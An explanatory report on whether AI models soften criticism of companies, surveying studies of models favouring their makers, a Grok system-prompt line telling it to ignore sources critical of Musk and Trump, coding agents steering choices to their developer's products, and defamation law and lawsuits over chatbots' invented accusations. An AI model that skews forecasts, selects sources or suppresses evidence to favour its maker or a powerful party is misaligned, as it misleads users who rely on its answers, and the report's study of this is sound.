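Models from the first four companies favoured their makers, and the other three companies' models showed no clear sign of doing so. The shift for xAI was about 0.6 points on the five-point scale. For OpenAI it was about 0.14 points, which a user would be very unlikely to notice in a single answer. The estimates for DeepSeek and Alibaba are based on at most 15 and 12 stories, respectively.

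This design can't detect general caution, because it subtracts how kindly each model treats companies in general. The models' refusals offer some evidence about it, though. Finke and Casper found very few, all from Anthropic's models, and most of these replies still discussed the story while declining to take one side. Some of the fuller refusals protected the criticism. When a prompt asked for reasons why a story mattered less than it seemed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes declined to help make the problem look less serious.

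Models will readily discuss a damaging article about a large company when they are given the article. The study didn't include the same accusations without a source, so it can't show whether having the article made the models more likely to discuss them.

Anthropic's models did question whether a story was real more often when it was about Anthropic. A keyword search found signs of such doubt in 22% of their replies about Anthropic and 9% of their replies about other companies. This is close to the hedging in the claim, since the user had supplied the source. Many of the stories broke after the models' training data ended, but adjusting for that barely changed Anthropic's partiality score. Claude models may also expect to know more about Anthropic than about other companies, which would make an unfamiliar story about Anthropic look more suspicious.

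The study doesn't establish why models favour their makers. Finke and Casper suggest three possible explanations: the company intended it, caused it by accident (for instance, by training on its employees' writing), or built a model that came to protect the company without being taught to. The first two need no new assumptions about how models work. At all four companies whose models clearly favoured them, the newest model did so least. That could mean developers are fixing the problem, or that newer models are better at detecting when they are being tested.

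### The benefit of the doubt

A model's assumptions can benefit companies other than its maker. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, tested whether a company's name changes how a model labels a sentence about it. They had GPT-5.1 write about 1,000 sentences for each of several tasks, including one on regulatory violations, and inserted the names of 1,200 companies. Each sentence contained enough evidence to determine the correct label, regardless of the company named. Sixteen open models then labelled the sentences.

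Google received the most favourable labels, on average 0.82 standard deviations better than the typical company, and Microsoft came second at 0.69. Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, came last at −0.59. None of the sixteen models came from Google, so a bias towards a model's own maker can't explain Google's lead.

Power doesn't explain the pattern very well either. Financial companies did better than average when models judged their products and worse than average when models looked for violations. TEPCO, the large Japanese utility that ran the Fukushima nuclear plant, scored −0.28. The models seem to have learned each company's reputation from their training text and to give less weight to new evidence of wrongdoing when that reputation is good.

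The pattern already exists in base models, and Elbouanani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning weakens it, which counts against harmlessness training as the source. The size of the reduction is uncertain because they print the same pair of figures for this result and for a different one. However, the models only chose labels for single sentences, and a model that labels a violation correctly could still soften it in an article.

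For most individual companies outside the AI industry, the only evidence comes from campaigners' own trials. John Donovan, a long-standing critic of Shell, has published chatbots' answers to his questions about the oil company. These trials are anecdotal because Donovan chooses which questions to ask and which answers to publish, and he doesn't compare Shell with another oil company. They are mainly useful for suggesting questions for a proper test.

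### Forecasts and advice

Favouritism can also affect answers that aren't about the company's conduct. In one test from *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user considering investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst in the next five years. The researchers used three wordings of the question, changed only the company's name within each wording, and collected 1,000 answers for each combination of wording and company. They tested six companies.

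Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the user was considering Anthropic rather than OpenAI. Its estimate for Anthropic was about 3 percentage points below its average for the five other companies. The gap was 6.5 points for Opus 4.7 and 2.3 for Opus 4.6. Two GPT models showed no gap, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was about 1 point more pessimistic when the user named Google.

The Claude models often mentioned that Anthropic had made them, but rarely that this had affected their estimates. An investor who read only that the model had a conflict of interest wouldn't know whether to adjust its estimate up or down.

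A critic who reanalysed the published data raised a serious objection, that Opus 4.8 and Gemini may both simply rate Anthropic as a safer investment. Anthropic did not make Gemini, but Gemini also gave its lowest estimate when the user named Anthropic. Naming Anthropic rather than no company shifted Gemini's estimate by most of the amount it shifted Opus 4.8's. The critic also found that the gap between the estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI varied about fivefold across the three wordings, so it might not appear with other wordings.

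The researchers agreed that more wordings of the bubble question would have been better. They replied that models often treat the question as partly about the named company, and that this explains Gemini's pessimism about Google but not all of Claude's optimism about Anthropic. Their reply doesn't explain why Gemini was also optimistic about Anthropic. The bubble question alone is therefore weak evidence of favouritism.

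The researchers reply more convincingly that two of their other tests leave less room for such an explanation. In one, the user quotes a social media post that criticises language models and tags an AI company, then asks how likely any company is to reach human-level AI with such models. The tag shouldn't matter, but Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3 points higher when the post tagged Anthropic.

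In the other test, an engineer with an interesting job has a better-paid but duller offer and asks only for relevant research papers. According to one well-known paper, employees can reshape a dull job into a more meaningful one. Claude Fable 5 listed this paper in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15% when the engineer would be leaving Anthropic. When Anthropic had made the offer, Claude also described the paper in terms more favourable to leaving the current job, and 55% of its answers mentioned a possible conflict of interest.

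The job test is the more relevant to criticism because it measures what a model chooses to include. A list of papers can lean towards one employer even if every paper is real and every summary is defensible. A model could select facts about a company's court record in the same way. Betley and colleagues didn't test that, and they developed most of their tasks by trying them on Claude models, so the results are a poor basis for ranking companies.

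### Loyalty that depends on the product

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) tested whether models have a more basic preference for themselves. Across five studies and about 20,000 queries, they mostly asked models to match pleasant and unpleasant words with one of two names. The public web versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 made the choice that favoured themselves between 87% and 98% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

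The preference disappeared when the researchers used GPT-4o through OpenAI's developer interface. Without the chat product's standing instructions, the model seemed unable to identify itself. When the researchers added a line telling GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, it gave OpenAI the favourable match over Google 98% of the time, compared with 10% when they told it that it was a rival model.

If training had made the model loyal to OpenAI, its preference could hardly have reversed like this. GPT-4o seems to have learned to associate good things with whatever model it takes itself to be, and by extension with that model's maker. The effects on practical decisions were much smaller. For example, when GPT-4o was told its real identity, it gave a job candidate who praised GPT an average rating of 5.17 and one who praised Gemini 4.98.

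Tests on coding agents, which use a language model to write and run software, had similar results. *The Quiet Bundling* describes three experiments on Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In the first, the agents graded 25 pieces of code under different authors' names, and neither meaningfully favoured code with its own company's label.

Betley and colleagues got a different result when agents had to pick the best of four answers labelled with different models' names. On a set of mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose the answer labelled as an older Claude model's 37% of the time and the one labelled as GPT-4o's 26% of the time, although one model had written all the answers. On a second set of questions, telling the agents to load only the data needed for a fair assessment removed the bias. Favouritism in grading may therefore depend on whether the agent is scoring one piece of work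 or choosing between several.

The other two experiments in *The Quiet Bundling* found strong preferences for the developer's own products. When a program needed to call an AI model, Claude Code chose Anthropic's software more than 80% of the time and Codex chose OpenAI's almost every time. When asked to pick a model as a judge, both nearly always picked one from their own developer. Codex often changed its choice if the prompt described the rival as better, but Claude Code rarely did.

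Much of Claude Code's persistence in choosing Anthropic's software came from the product around the model. When the prompt favoured OpenAI's software, Claude Code still chose Anthropic's 88% of the time, compared with 16% for the same model without the surrounding product. For appointing a judge, the figures were 92% and 7%. Claude Code's built-in material includes a description of a tool for using Anthropic's software, and in at least one case the model's written reasoning cited it as a reason for its choice.

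Only one of these comparisons between product and model involves awkward questions about a company. In *Relative Bias*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2025) asked Meta's chatbot and the open version of Llama 4, the model behind it, ten questions on sensitive topics about Meta. The chatbot was clearly more evasive than the other models in the test, while the open version was not. Ten questions is a small sample, and Meta may have changed the model itself for the chatbot, as well as its instructions or filters. But the result could explain why Finke and Casper, who tested Meta's models without the chatbot, found no favouritism towards the company.

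### Grok's instruction to ignore sources

In February 2025, users noticed that the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to The Independent, users could find the line because xAI lets them see Grok's instructions.

Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed the change. He said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone for confirmation, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI removed it as soon as users pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He also said the change was "obviously not in line with our values" (The Decoder, 2025). Outsiders can't check who approved the line.

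The change came from a one-sentence instruction that an employee added to the system prompt, and removing it undid the change, so this is not evidence about harmlessness training. The model itself readily criticised its owner. When Fortune asked Grok about Musk for Nolan's report, it answered that Musk "amplifies disinformation".

The instruction still produced the claimed pattern more exactly than any of the training effects above. It excluded sources from consideration but didn't restrict opinions. Days earlier, Grok had told users that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. Someone who tested Grok without seeing the instruction could have found that it insulted both men but avoided documented criticism of them, and could easily have blamed safety training.

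A broader instruction followed in July 2025, when xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*. Because the instruction named nobody, it could have led Grok to give less weight to press reports about any company or government, and to outsiders this would have looked like general caution.

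### Telling caution, favouritism and orders apart

A single answer can't show which of the three is the cause, so a tester needs to change the company, the product and the model's stated identity one at a time.

| Change | General caution | Favouritism | Ordered suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about comparable misconduct by the maker and by other companies | Equally soft for all | Softer for the maker | Softer for whatever the order covers |
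| Remove the product's instructions and filters | Stays | May stay or weaken | Disappears |
| Tell the model that another company made it | Stays | May move to that company | Stays with the original target |

The first test also needs models from several developers. Favouritism is more likely if only Google's models are gentle with Google. If every model is, the cause is probably Google's reputation or the facts of the case. The headline result on the AI bubble lacked this comparison.

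The February instruction to Grok fits the last column. It applied to Trump, who had no part in making the model, and its effect ended when xAI removed it.

Outsiders can't easily run the second test, because few companies publish their instructions as xAI does, and a developer may filter replies even when other businesses use its model directly. The tests also can't show whether a company ordered favouritism that came from training. If managers had the model trained on flattering answers about the company, the result would look exactly like accidental favouritism, and only internal records or a witness could show that it was deliberate.

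General caution is easier to isolate, because a tester can choose a company with no connection to AI, such as the paint-solvent maker Tarrowby. If a model tested without product instructions softened a real court judgment against such a company, and softened it more than an unsourced accusation of the same offence, bias toward its developer and instructions to protect the company would both be unlikely explanations.

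## How does defamation law treat sourced criticism?

Defamation law in the United States and England gives strong protection to sourced criticism and little to unsupported accusations. It also makes suing harder for powerful targets than for obscure ones. A model that had learned its caution from these rules would readily report Tarrowby's fine (a) and hesitate most over the unsourced bribery accusation (c), which is the opposite of suppressing well-sourced criticism of powerful institutions.

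A company that sues over a true statement can lose and still force the critic to spend years and a great deal of money on the defense. Fear of such suits could make a publisher avoid documented accusations that the law allows.

### What a claimant has to prove

Defamation includes libel, which is usually written, and slander, which is usually spoken. The claimant has to show that the defendant communicated a statement to someone else, and that the statement was about the claimant and damaging to their reputation. Truth normally defeats the claim, but countries differ on who has to prove it.

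English courts presume that a damaging statement is false, so a defendant who relies on truth has to prove it. American law once worked the same way. The US Supreme Court's *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co* (1990) describes how the Court changed this in *Hepps* (1986). Someone who sues the media over a matter of public concern now has to prove that the statement is false. The Court accepted that this would protect some false statements that nobody can disprove, because the old rule deterred people from publishing true ones.

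American claimants also have to prove fault, which means at least carelessness. English claimants don't, but under the *Defamation Act 2013* they have to show that the statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. A body that trades for profit, such as Tarrowby, must also show that this harm has caused it serious financial loss or is likely to. Its directors would not have to show financial loss if they sued as individuals.

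### Criticism of the powerful

The most important American case began with a full-page advertisement supporting the civil rights movement, which the New York Times printed in March 1960. The advertisement described police action against students in Montgomery, Alabama, and got several facts wrong. It said the police had arrested Martin Luther King seven times, when they had arrested him four times, and that the students' dining hall had been padlocked, when it had not. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner who supervised the police, sued for libel, although the advertisement never named him.

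An Alabama jury awarded Sullivan the full $500,000 he had asked for, though he had not tried to prove a financial loss. Only about 394 copies of that day's paper had circulated in the state, so the award came to nearly $1,270 per copy.

In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court overturned a libel award against the Times over an advertisement it had published. Since then, a public official who sues over a false statement about official conduct has had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Nobody at the Times had checked the advertisement against the paper's own reporting, but the Court held that the evidence did not show actual malice.

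The Court worried mainly that critics would become too cautious. Alabama already allowed truth as a defence, but critics who have to prove every detail may keep quiet about something true "because of doubt whether it can be proved in court", or because a defence costs too much. The Court compared them to a bookseller who can be punished for selling an obscene book even without knowing what is in it. Such a bookseller would stock only books they had inspected, so customers would lose access to many lawful ones. Training that penalises a model for every false accusation and gives it no credit for true ones would create a similar incentive to withhold true criticism.

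Later cases extended the actual malice rule to public figures, meaning people whose fame or role in public affairs gives them influence. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Court gave private individuals more protection. They need to prove only some degree of fault, but they must prove actual malice to collect punitive damages, or to collect any damages without proof of harm. The Court reasoned that public figures need less protection because they can usually answer their critics through the media and have chosen to expose themselves to scrutiny. Both reasons apply much better to a multinational company than to a corner shop. American courts disagree about when a company counts as a public figure, so Tarrowby might have to prove actual malice, or it might have to prove only carelessness.

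English law bars government bodies from suing for defamation, though it has no actual malice rule. In *Derbyshire County Council v Times Newspapers* (1993), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled that a council could not sue for libel because people must be free to criticise an elected body. The same principle covers central government. A minister can still sue over a personal accusation, so it is much riskier to write that a minister stole money than that the ministry wasted it.

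Australia restricts companies in a similar way. Since 2006, most for-profit companies with ten or more employees have been unable to sue for defamation there. They can still sue for injurious falsehood, but they must prove that the statement was false and malicious and caused them financial loss. Directors can still sue for defamation if the statement identifies them.

The rules on who may sue leave the most room for criticism of governments and, in Australia, large companies, which is the opposite of what the second part of the claim describes. If a model were more cautious about criticizing these targets than small firms, it couldn't have learned that caution from these rules.

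### Opinions that imply facts

Writing "in my opinion" provides less protection than many people assume. *Milkovich* arose after a newspaper columnist wrote that an Ohio high school wrestling coach had lied under oath about a brawl involving his team. An Ohio court treated the column as protected opinion, partly because it appeared on the sports page, where readers expect exaggeration.

The US Supreme Court reversed that decision. The column implied that the coach had committed perjury, which a court could check by comparing the coach's testimony at two hearings. In the Court's example, "In my opinion Jones is a liar" implies that the speaker knows of facts that show Jones lied, and it can harm Jones as much as "Jones is a liar" does.

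The Court declined to create a separate exemption for opinion, but existing rules already protected much of it. A media defendant can be liable for a statement about a matter of public concern only if the statement is provably false. The Court gave the example of saying that a mayor "shows his abysmal ignorance" by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin, a claim no evidence could disprove. The rules also protect obvious exaggeration. In an earlier case, a newspaper had reported that people at public meetings called a property developer's negotiating position "blackmail", and the Court ruled that no reader would have thought they were accusing the developer of a crime.

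The insult to Tarrowby (b) falls between these examples. Nobody can measure which firm in an industry is the least honest, so an American court would probably treat the statement as opinion. But if the context suggested that the writer knew of particular lies, Tarrowby could argue that the statement implied false facts.

In England, the *Defamation Act 2013* provides a defence of honest opinion with three conditions:

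1. The statement was an opinion.
2. It indicated its basis, in general or specific terms.
3. An honest person could have held the opinion on the basis of a fact that existed at the time, or of something asserted in an earlier privileged statement, such as a protected report of a court case.

The defence fails if the claimant shows that the defendant didn't hold the opinion. According to the official *Defamation Act 2013 Explanatory Notes*, the basis for the opinion can be implicit, so a restaurant critic doesn't have to list every dish.

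Statement (b) gives no basis for its opinion, so it would fail the second condition unless the surrounding text supplied one. Mentioning the fine would help, as in "A court fined Tarrowby for dumping solvent, and in my view it is the least honest firm in its industry." A single fine is weak support for such a broad judgement, but an honest person could hold a harsh or unfair view based on it. So in England, citing a source protects a critic's opinions as well as their factual claims.

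### Reports of courts and official bodies

Statement (a) is protected both because it is true and because it reports a court judgment. Most American states have a fair report privilege, which protects a fair and accurate account of an official proceeding or document even if an accusation in it turns out to be false. A newspaper that accurately reports a judgment against Tarrowby doesn't have to do its own investigation of the river.

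English law has similar privileges. The *Defamation Act 2013* extended one of them to fair and accurate summaries of documents that a court anywhere in the world has made available. Another covers summaries of notices that governments and public authorities issue to inform the public, which would include many regulators' findings. These privileges are "qualified", meaning a publisher who acts with malice loses them.

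The summary still has to be accurate. If the judgment covered one incident, the privilege protects "a court fined Tarrowby for dumping solvent" but not "a court found that Tarrowby has poisoned the river for years". If an appeal court has overturned the fine, an article that presents it as final is no longer fair, and a language model could easily make this mistake if its training data ended before the appeal.

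### Accusations that nobody has proved

English law protects some investigative journalism even if its accusations are wrong. The defence comes from *Reynolds v Times Newspapers*, in which Albert Reynolds, a former Irish prime minister, sued over an article that accused him of misleading parliament. In 1999 the House of Lords ruled that a newspaper could defend a story it couldn't prove if it had acted responsibly. The judges considered matters such as the quality of the source, the steps taken to check the story, and whether the article included the target's side. The newspaper lost because its article had left out Reynolds's explanation.

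The *Defamation Act 2013* replaced this judge-made defence with a statutory one based on the same principles. The defendant has to show that the statement was on a matter of public interest, and that they reasonably believed publishing it was in the public interest. Judges have to allow for editorial judgement when deciding whether the belief was reasonable.

One of the cases behind the new wording, *Flood v Times Newspapers*, closely resembles the bribery claim (c). The Times had named a police officer under investigation for allegedly taking bribes. In 2012 the UK Supreme Court upheld the paper's defence, because its journalists had done enough work to justify publication. But the paper had left the article on its website unchanged after learning that the investigation had found no case against the officer, and a lower court had already ruled that the defence didn't cover that period.

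Canada's Supreme Court created a comparable defence, responsible communication, in *Grant v. Torstar* (2009). Anyone, including bloggers, can use it if they publish on a matter of public interest and take reasonable care to verify the accusation.

These defences favour publishers who check their claims. Someone who publishes (c) without evidence can't use them, but a reporter with documents and several witnesses might be able to, even if no one has been convicted.

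### The three statements compared

Suppose a newspaper publishes each Tarrowby statement alone, and the publisher has no evidence beyond what the statement cites.

| Statement | United States | England |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Cited fine | Well protected, by truth and the fair report privilege | Well protected, by truth and the privilege for summaries of court documents |
| (b) Insult | Probably protected, unless readers would take it to imply specific false facts | Honest opinion fails without a basis, but Tarrowby would struggle to show serious financial loss |
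| (c) Unsourced bribery claim | At risk if the claimant can prove it false and prove fault | At risk unless the publisher can prove the bribery |

The United States and England both protect (a) most and (c) least. They differ more over (b). An American court would ask whether anyone could prove it false, while an English court would also ask what it was based on.

The bribery claim is dangerous partly because it accuses a company's directors, a group small enough that each of them could probably argue the statement refers to them personally. If that argument succeeded in England, they would not have to prove financial loss.

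Even (c) has some protection in the United States. If the directors were public figures, they would need clear and convincing evidence of actual malice, and a failure to check alone isn't enough. But the Supreme Court said in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) that a publisher who relies entirely on an unverified anonymous phone call may be acting recklessly.

As noted in the first section, a developer might have a weak legal reason to be more lenient about (b) than about (a). Comparing the two countries' laws weakens that reason further, because neither country protects a bare insult more than an accurate report of a judgment.

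### Why "it is alleged that" is not a defence

A cautious model might try to make the bribery claim safer by adding "it is alleged that". In England this gives little protection because of the repetition rule. The *Explanatory Notes* say that defendants can't escape liability by proving that they were "only repeating what someone else had said". The publisher has to prove that the directors bribed inspectors, not just that somebody accused them of it.

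Careful wording can reduce the seriousness of an allegation. English courts distinguish between saying that someone is guilty, that there are reasonable grounds to suspect them, and that there are grounds for an investigation. A publisher has to prove only the allegation that readers would take from the words. But the evidence for suspicion generally has to come from what the person accused did, and a rumour about them isn't enough.

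One exception is the privilege for court and government documents, which lets a publisher repeat their contents. Another is the protection in the *Defamation Act 2013* for neutral reporting of a dispute. If Tarrowby and a campaign group accuse each other of lying, and a newspaper reports both sides accurately and impartially, a court applying the public interest defence must disregard the newspaper's failure to check who was right.

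American law has a repetition rule too, but it is weaker because the plaintiff must prove fault. A small newspaper that repeats a story from a reputable news agency, with no reason to doubt it, usually hasn't been careless. Attributing a story to a good news source therefore protects a publisher more in the United States than in England.

Sources therefore differ in their legal value. If statement (a) cited a newspaper investigation instead of a judgment, it would still count as sourced criticism as defined here, because a reader could check it. But an English publisher could not rely on the privilege for court documents and might have to prove that Tarrowby dumped the solvent.

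The rule also makes some hedging pointless. The hedged version of the first section's sentence about the fine was "Some have alleged that Tarrowby may have had environmental issues." It replaces the judgment that would have protected the publisher with a rumour, which has no special protection. The publisher could still defend the hedged sentence as true, but the original was at least as safe and more informative.

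### The cost of being right

These protections matter only if a defendant can afford to use them. Campaigners call a lawsuit a SLAPP (strategic lawsuit against public participation) if its main purpose is to silence or exhaust a critic, which it can do even if the claimant loses. The Maltese journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia was facing 48 abusive cases when she was murdered in 2017, according to Agence Europe's *No EU Member State has met transposition deadline for Anti-SLAPP Directive*.

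Even a successful defence against a defamation claim can take months and a lot of money. Dan Neidle, a lawyer and investigative journalist in England, wrote about a tax barrister's involvement in a tax avoidance scheme, and the barrister sued him for £8 million. In March 2026 the High Court struck out the claim because of the barrister's conduct. The judge called the claim "oppressive" and said she would otherwise have been willing to strike it out as a SLAPP. In the International Bar Association's *Freedom of expression*, a campaigner from Index on Censorship says Neidle spent more than £146,000 and eight months on the case.

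Suppose a freelance writer earns £500 for an article about Tarrowby's fine and is certain to win any lawsuit over it. If a defence costs £146,000 and the court makes the company repay 70% of that, the writer still loses £43,800. The writer should therefore expect to lose money on the article if the chance of a suit is above about 1.1% (£500 divided by £43,800), even though every word is true. The repayment rate and the fee are invented, but a much higher fee would still leave the writer with a strong reason to choose another subject.

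The risk also depends on whether the target can afford to sue. A corner shop rarely can, while a multinational can pay for a long case out of its ordinary legal budget. So in practice a publisher may have more to fear from powerful targets, even though the rules give some of them fewer rights. This is the best legal explanation for the second part of the claim.

Defamation law might even explain some leniency towards insults. Tarrowby would struggle to show that a vague insult had cost it serious money, so an English court could dismiss its claim without considering the defences. A report that it had polluted a river might well lose it customers, and the publisher would then have to rely on truth or privilege. That should be quick if the publisher could point to a court judgment, but proving the findings of a newspaper investigation could take years. So a publisher who cared only about legal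 bills might prefer the insult to some kinds of sourced criticism. It would have no such reason to prefer the unsourced bribery claim, which would be at least as damaging as the sourced criticism and harder to defend.

### Laws against abusive suits

Most American states have anti-SLAPP laws, and California's is one of the strongest. It lets a defendant ask the court early to strike out a claim about speech on a public issue. The claimant then has to show a realistic chance of winning, and normally has to pay the defendant's legal fees if they fail. There is no equivalent federal law, so a critic's protection depends partly on where the claimant sues.

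The law in England and Wales is narrower, letting judges strike out a SLAPP before trial only if it concerns economic crime. In Tarrowby's case, someone who reported well-documented bribery could ask for this protection but someone who reported the river pollution could not, because bribery is an economic crime and dumping solvent is not. Members of the UK Parliament introduced two bills in June 2026 that would filter out SLAPPs on other subjects at an early stage.

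The European Union adopted a directive against SLAPPs in 2024. It lets defendants ask for the early dismissal of manifestly unfounded claims, protects them from some of the financial pressure, and shields them from certain judgments by courts outside the EU (Giufrè, 2026, *Italy's anti-SLAPP law*). But member states have to provide these protections only in civil cases with a cross-border element. A country that does the minimum therefore leaves most cases uncovered, since only 8.5% of recorded SLAPPs in Europe have a cross-border element, according to the Coalition Against SLAPPs in Europe (CASE), a campaign network.

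Member states had until 7 May 2026 to put the directive into national law, and most were late. *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline* (van Houtert and Pasqua, 2026) lists final laws in seven of the 26 countries that the directive binds: Cyprus, France, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia and Sweden. (Denmark has an opt-out.) In July the European Commission began legal proceedings against 14 countries, including Germany, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands, for not reporting complete measures (EAPIL, *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition*, 2026).

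Italy has since adopted a law, but Giufrè says that it covers only cross-border civil cases and defines "cross-border" more narrowly than the directive does. Spain still had no law in early November, according to El Plural's *La Directiva Europea anti-SLAPP que España no ha llegado a transponer* (2026). Austria was still considering a bill at the end of that month. It would be considerably more useful than Italy's law because it would also cover domestic cases.

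But the Austrian government has also weakened the bill's penalties. An early draft let courts fine an abusive claimant up to 100 times the value of the claim, and the current draft caps the fine at three times. In an open letter published in *Austria* (Komarova, 2026), seven press freedom groups object that rich claimants could easily afford such a fine.

France's law applies to both domestic and cross-border cases, which Giufrè holds up as a model. But Granchet (2026), in *Transposition de la directive anti-SLAPP en droit français*, describes the law as a disappointment for defenders of free expression. Scottish Legal News' *Aberdeen academic addresses European Parliament on anti-SLAPP protections* reports that Justin Borg-Barthet, a law professor at the University of Aberdeen, told members of the European Parliament that several of the countries that had acted had adopted "only minimal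 compliance measures".

### Criminal defamation

The directive doesn't cover criminal cases, although CASE found that they made up 20% of the SLAPPs it recorded. Croatia also left them out of the law it passed in June 2026, and opposition politicians warned that abusive claimants would switch to criminal complaints, according to *Izglasan zakon protiv SLAPP tužbi* (Delač, 2026).

According to UNESCO, about 160 countries still have criminal defamation laws. In Austria, a person who accuses someone of dishonourable conduct through the mass media can face up to a year in prison, and press freedom groups have written to the government asking it to abolish the offence. England abolished criminal libel in 2010, but some American states still have it.

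Civil damages can deter criticism more than the threat of prison. In *Sullivan*, the Court noted that the $500,000 award against the Times was a thousand times the maximum fine under Alabama's criminal libel law. The Times also lacked the safeguards of a criminal trial, such as proof beyond reasonable doubt, and faced four more suits over the same advertisement.

Truth is not always a complete defence to a criminal defamation charge. Japan's criminal code covers damaging statements of fact whether they are true or false, but exempts true statements published for the public benefit on a matter of public interest. A report of Tarrowby's fine should qualify for the exemption, but the publisher would have to justify publishing it as well as prove that it was true.

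## Does the legal risk to AI developers explain the caution?

Legal risk gives developers good reason to stop their models from inventing accusations, but much less reason to stop them from reporting documented ones. Nearly all known lawsuits over AI output concern statements that a model made up or attached to the wrong party. They are a reason to be stricter about the unsourced bribery claim against Tarrowby's directors (c) than about the cited fine (a).

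Legal risk is a weaker reason for caution when criticism is well sourced, but it is still a reason. A model can misreport a real court judgment, and a developer that wins a lawsuit still has to pay its lawyers. OpenAI also responded to some legal risks by blocking people's names, which suppressed true statements along with false ones.

### Who publishes a chatbot's statement?

The publisher could be the developer, a business that builds the model into its product, or a user who repeats the accusation. The user is the easiest case, since repeating an accusation generally counts as making it. Most of the legal argument is about the developer.

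In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. Someone defamed in a Facebook post, for example, usually can't sue Facebook. The protection doesn't cover content that a company helped create, and a chatbot composes its own sentences. In *Can AI Libel You?*, the law professors Volokh and Bambauer therefore conclude that Section 230 doesn't cover AI-generated text.

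Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley argue in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) that Section 230 immunity depends on a system's technical design, and that a system that only quotes web pages has a stronger claim to it than one that writes its own summary. If courts accept that distinction, developers would have a legal incentive to have their systems quote the Tarrowby judgment word for word rather than summarize it.

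Courts have not settled whether Section 230 protects AI developers from liability for what their models generate. In *Bouck*, a judge let a claim proceed on the theory that a platform's generative tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content, but Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes that the decision doesn't bind other courts. When Google asked a Delaware court to dismiss a suit over its AI's statements, it didn't rely on Section 230.

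A regional court in Munich went further in May 2026 and held Google directly liable for AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. According to Vetrugno (2026), German law has long treated search engines as only indirectly liable for what they display. Google argued that it therefore had to act only after someone notified it of an obvious violation, but the court rejected that argument for AI Overviews. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court reasoned that the Overviews use their own words, that they contain claims found in no source, and that victims would otherwise have no remedy.

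Another German court left open whether the text of a health-related Overview was Google's own statement, according to heise's *Lawsuit against Google AI*.

No Australian court appears to have ruled on a chatbot's statement. In 2022 the country's High Court decided that Google had not published a newspaper article merely by linking to it. That reasoning would be hard to apply to a sentence that Google's own model wrote.

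### Fault when nobody wrote the words

American claimants have to prove fault. For public figures, this means proving actual malice, which is knowing that a statement is false or being reckless about whether it is true. Nobody at an AI company chooses the words of a particular reply, so courts ask what the company's staff knew. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge, Adams (2026), explained that a claimant must ultimately prove that the individuals responsible for the publication acted with actual malice.

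It is very hard to prove that a developer knew a model's statement was probably false before anyone complained about it. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI over a false accusation by ChatGPT, arguing that the company had marketed the chatbot as a research tool while knowing that it made things up. A Georgia court found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular reply would probably be false.

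The activist Robby Starbuck says he sent Google two letters about false statements before its AI produced the 22 statements in his lawsuit. Adams let the case proceed, holding that the letters might have reached staff who could have fixed the problem and did nothing. A developer therefore faces the most legal risk from people who have already complained, which gives it a reason to treat their names differently.

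As further evidence, Starbuck says that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him and to giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. In *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, Calvert (2026) draws attention to the theory that a chatbot's own confession can prove malice. A chatbot normally can't see other users' conversations, so the number is probably as unreliable as the accusations. But at this stage Delaware judges ask only whether a claimant could possibly succeed, and Adams declined to disregard the confession before seeing any evidence.

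Developers also rely on warnings that their products make mistakes. Such warnings helped OpenAI defend itself against Walters, according to its own lawyers at Gibson Dunn. The Munich court did not accept a similar argument. Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that the judges found that nothing in the Overview told readers it was unreliable. Warnings are an easy alternative to silence, but developers can't count on them everywhere.

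### What the lawsuits are about

The Walters case began when a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real complaint in a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary that accused Walters of embezzlement. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, calls the allegation "entirely fabricated". The court ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the reply as fact. Riehl knew that ChatGPT tended to make things up, and he found the claim suspicious (*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Eric Goldman's blog, 2025).

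Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a stronger case. It says Google's AI Overviews falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued the company, and that none of the pages Google cited contained the claim. One customer allegedly cancelled a $150,000 contract as a result. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) points out that Wolf River, unlike some earlier claimants, appears to be a private figure with evidence of real losses.

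Starbuck first sued Meta, whose chatbot had falsely said he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Claims Journal (2026) reports that he dropped the case. The two sides had settled in August 2025, and Meta took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. A lawsuit over one false claim can therefore influence how a company handles a much wider range of subjects.

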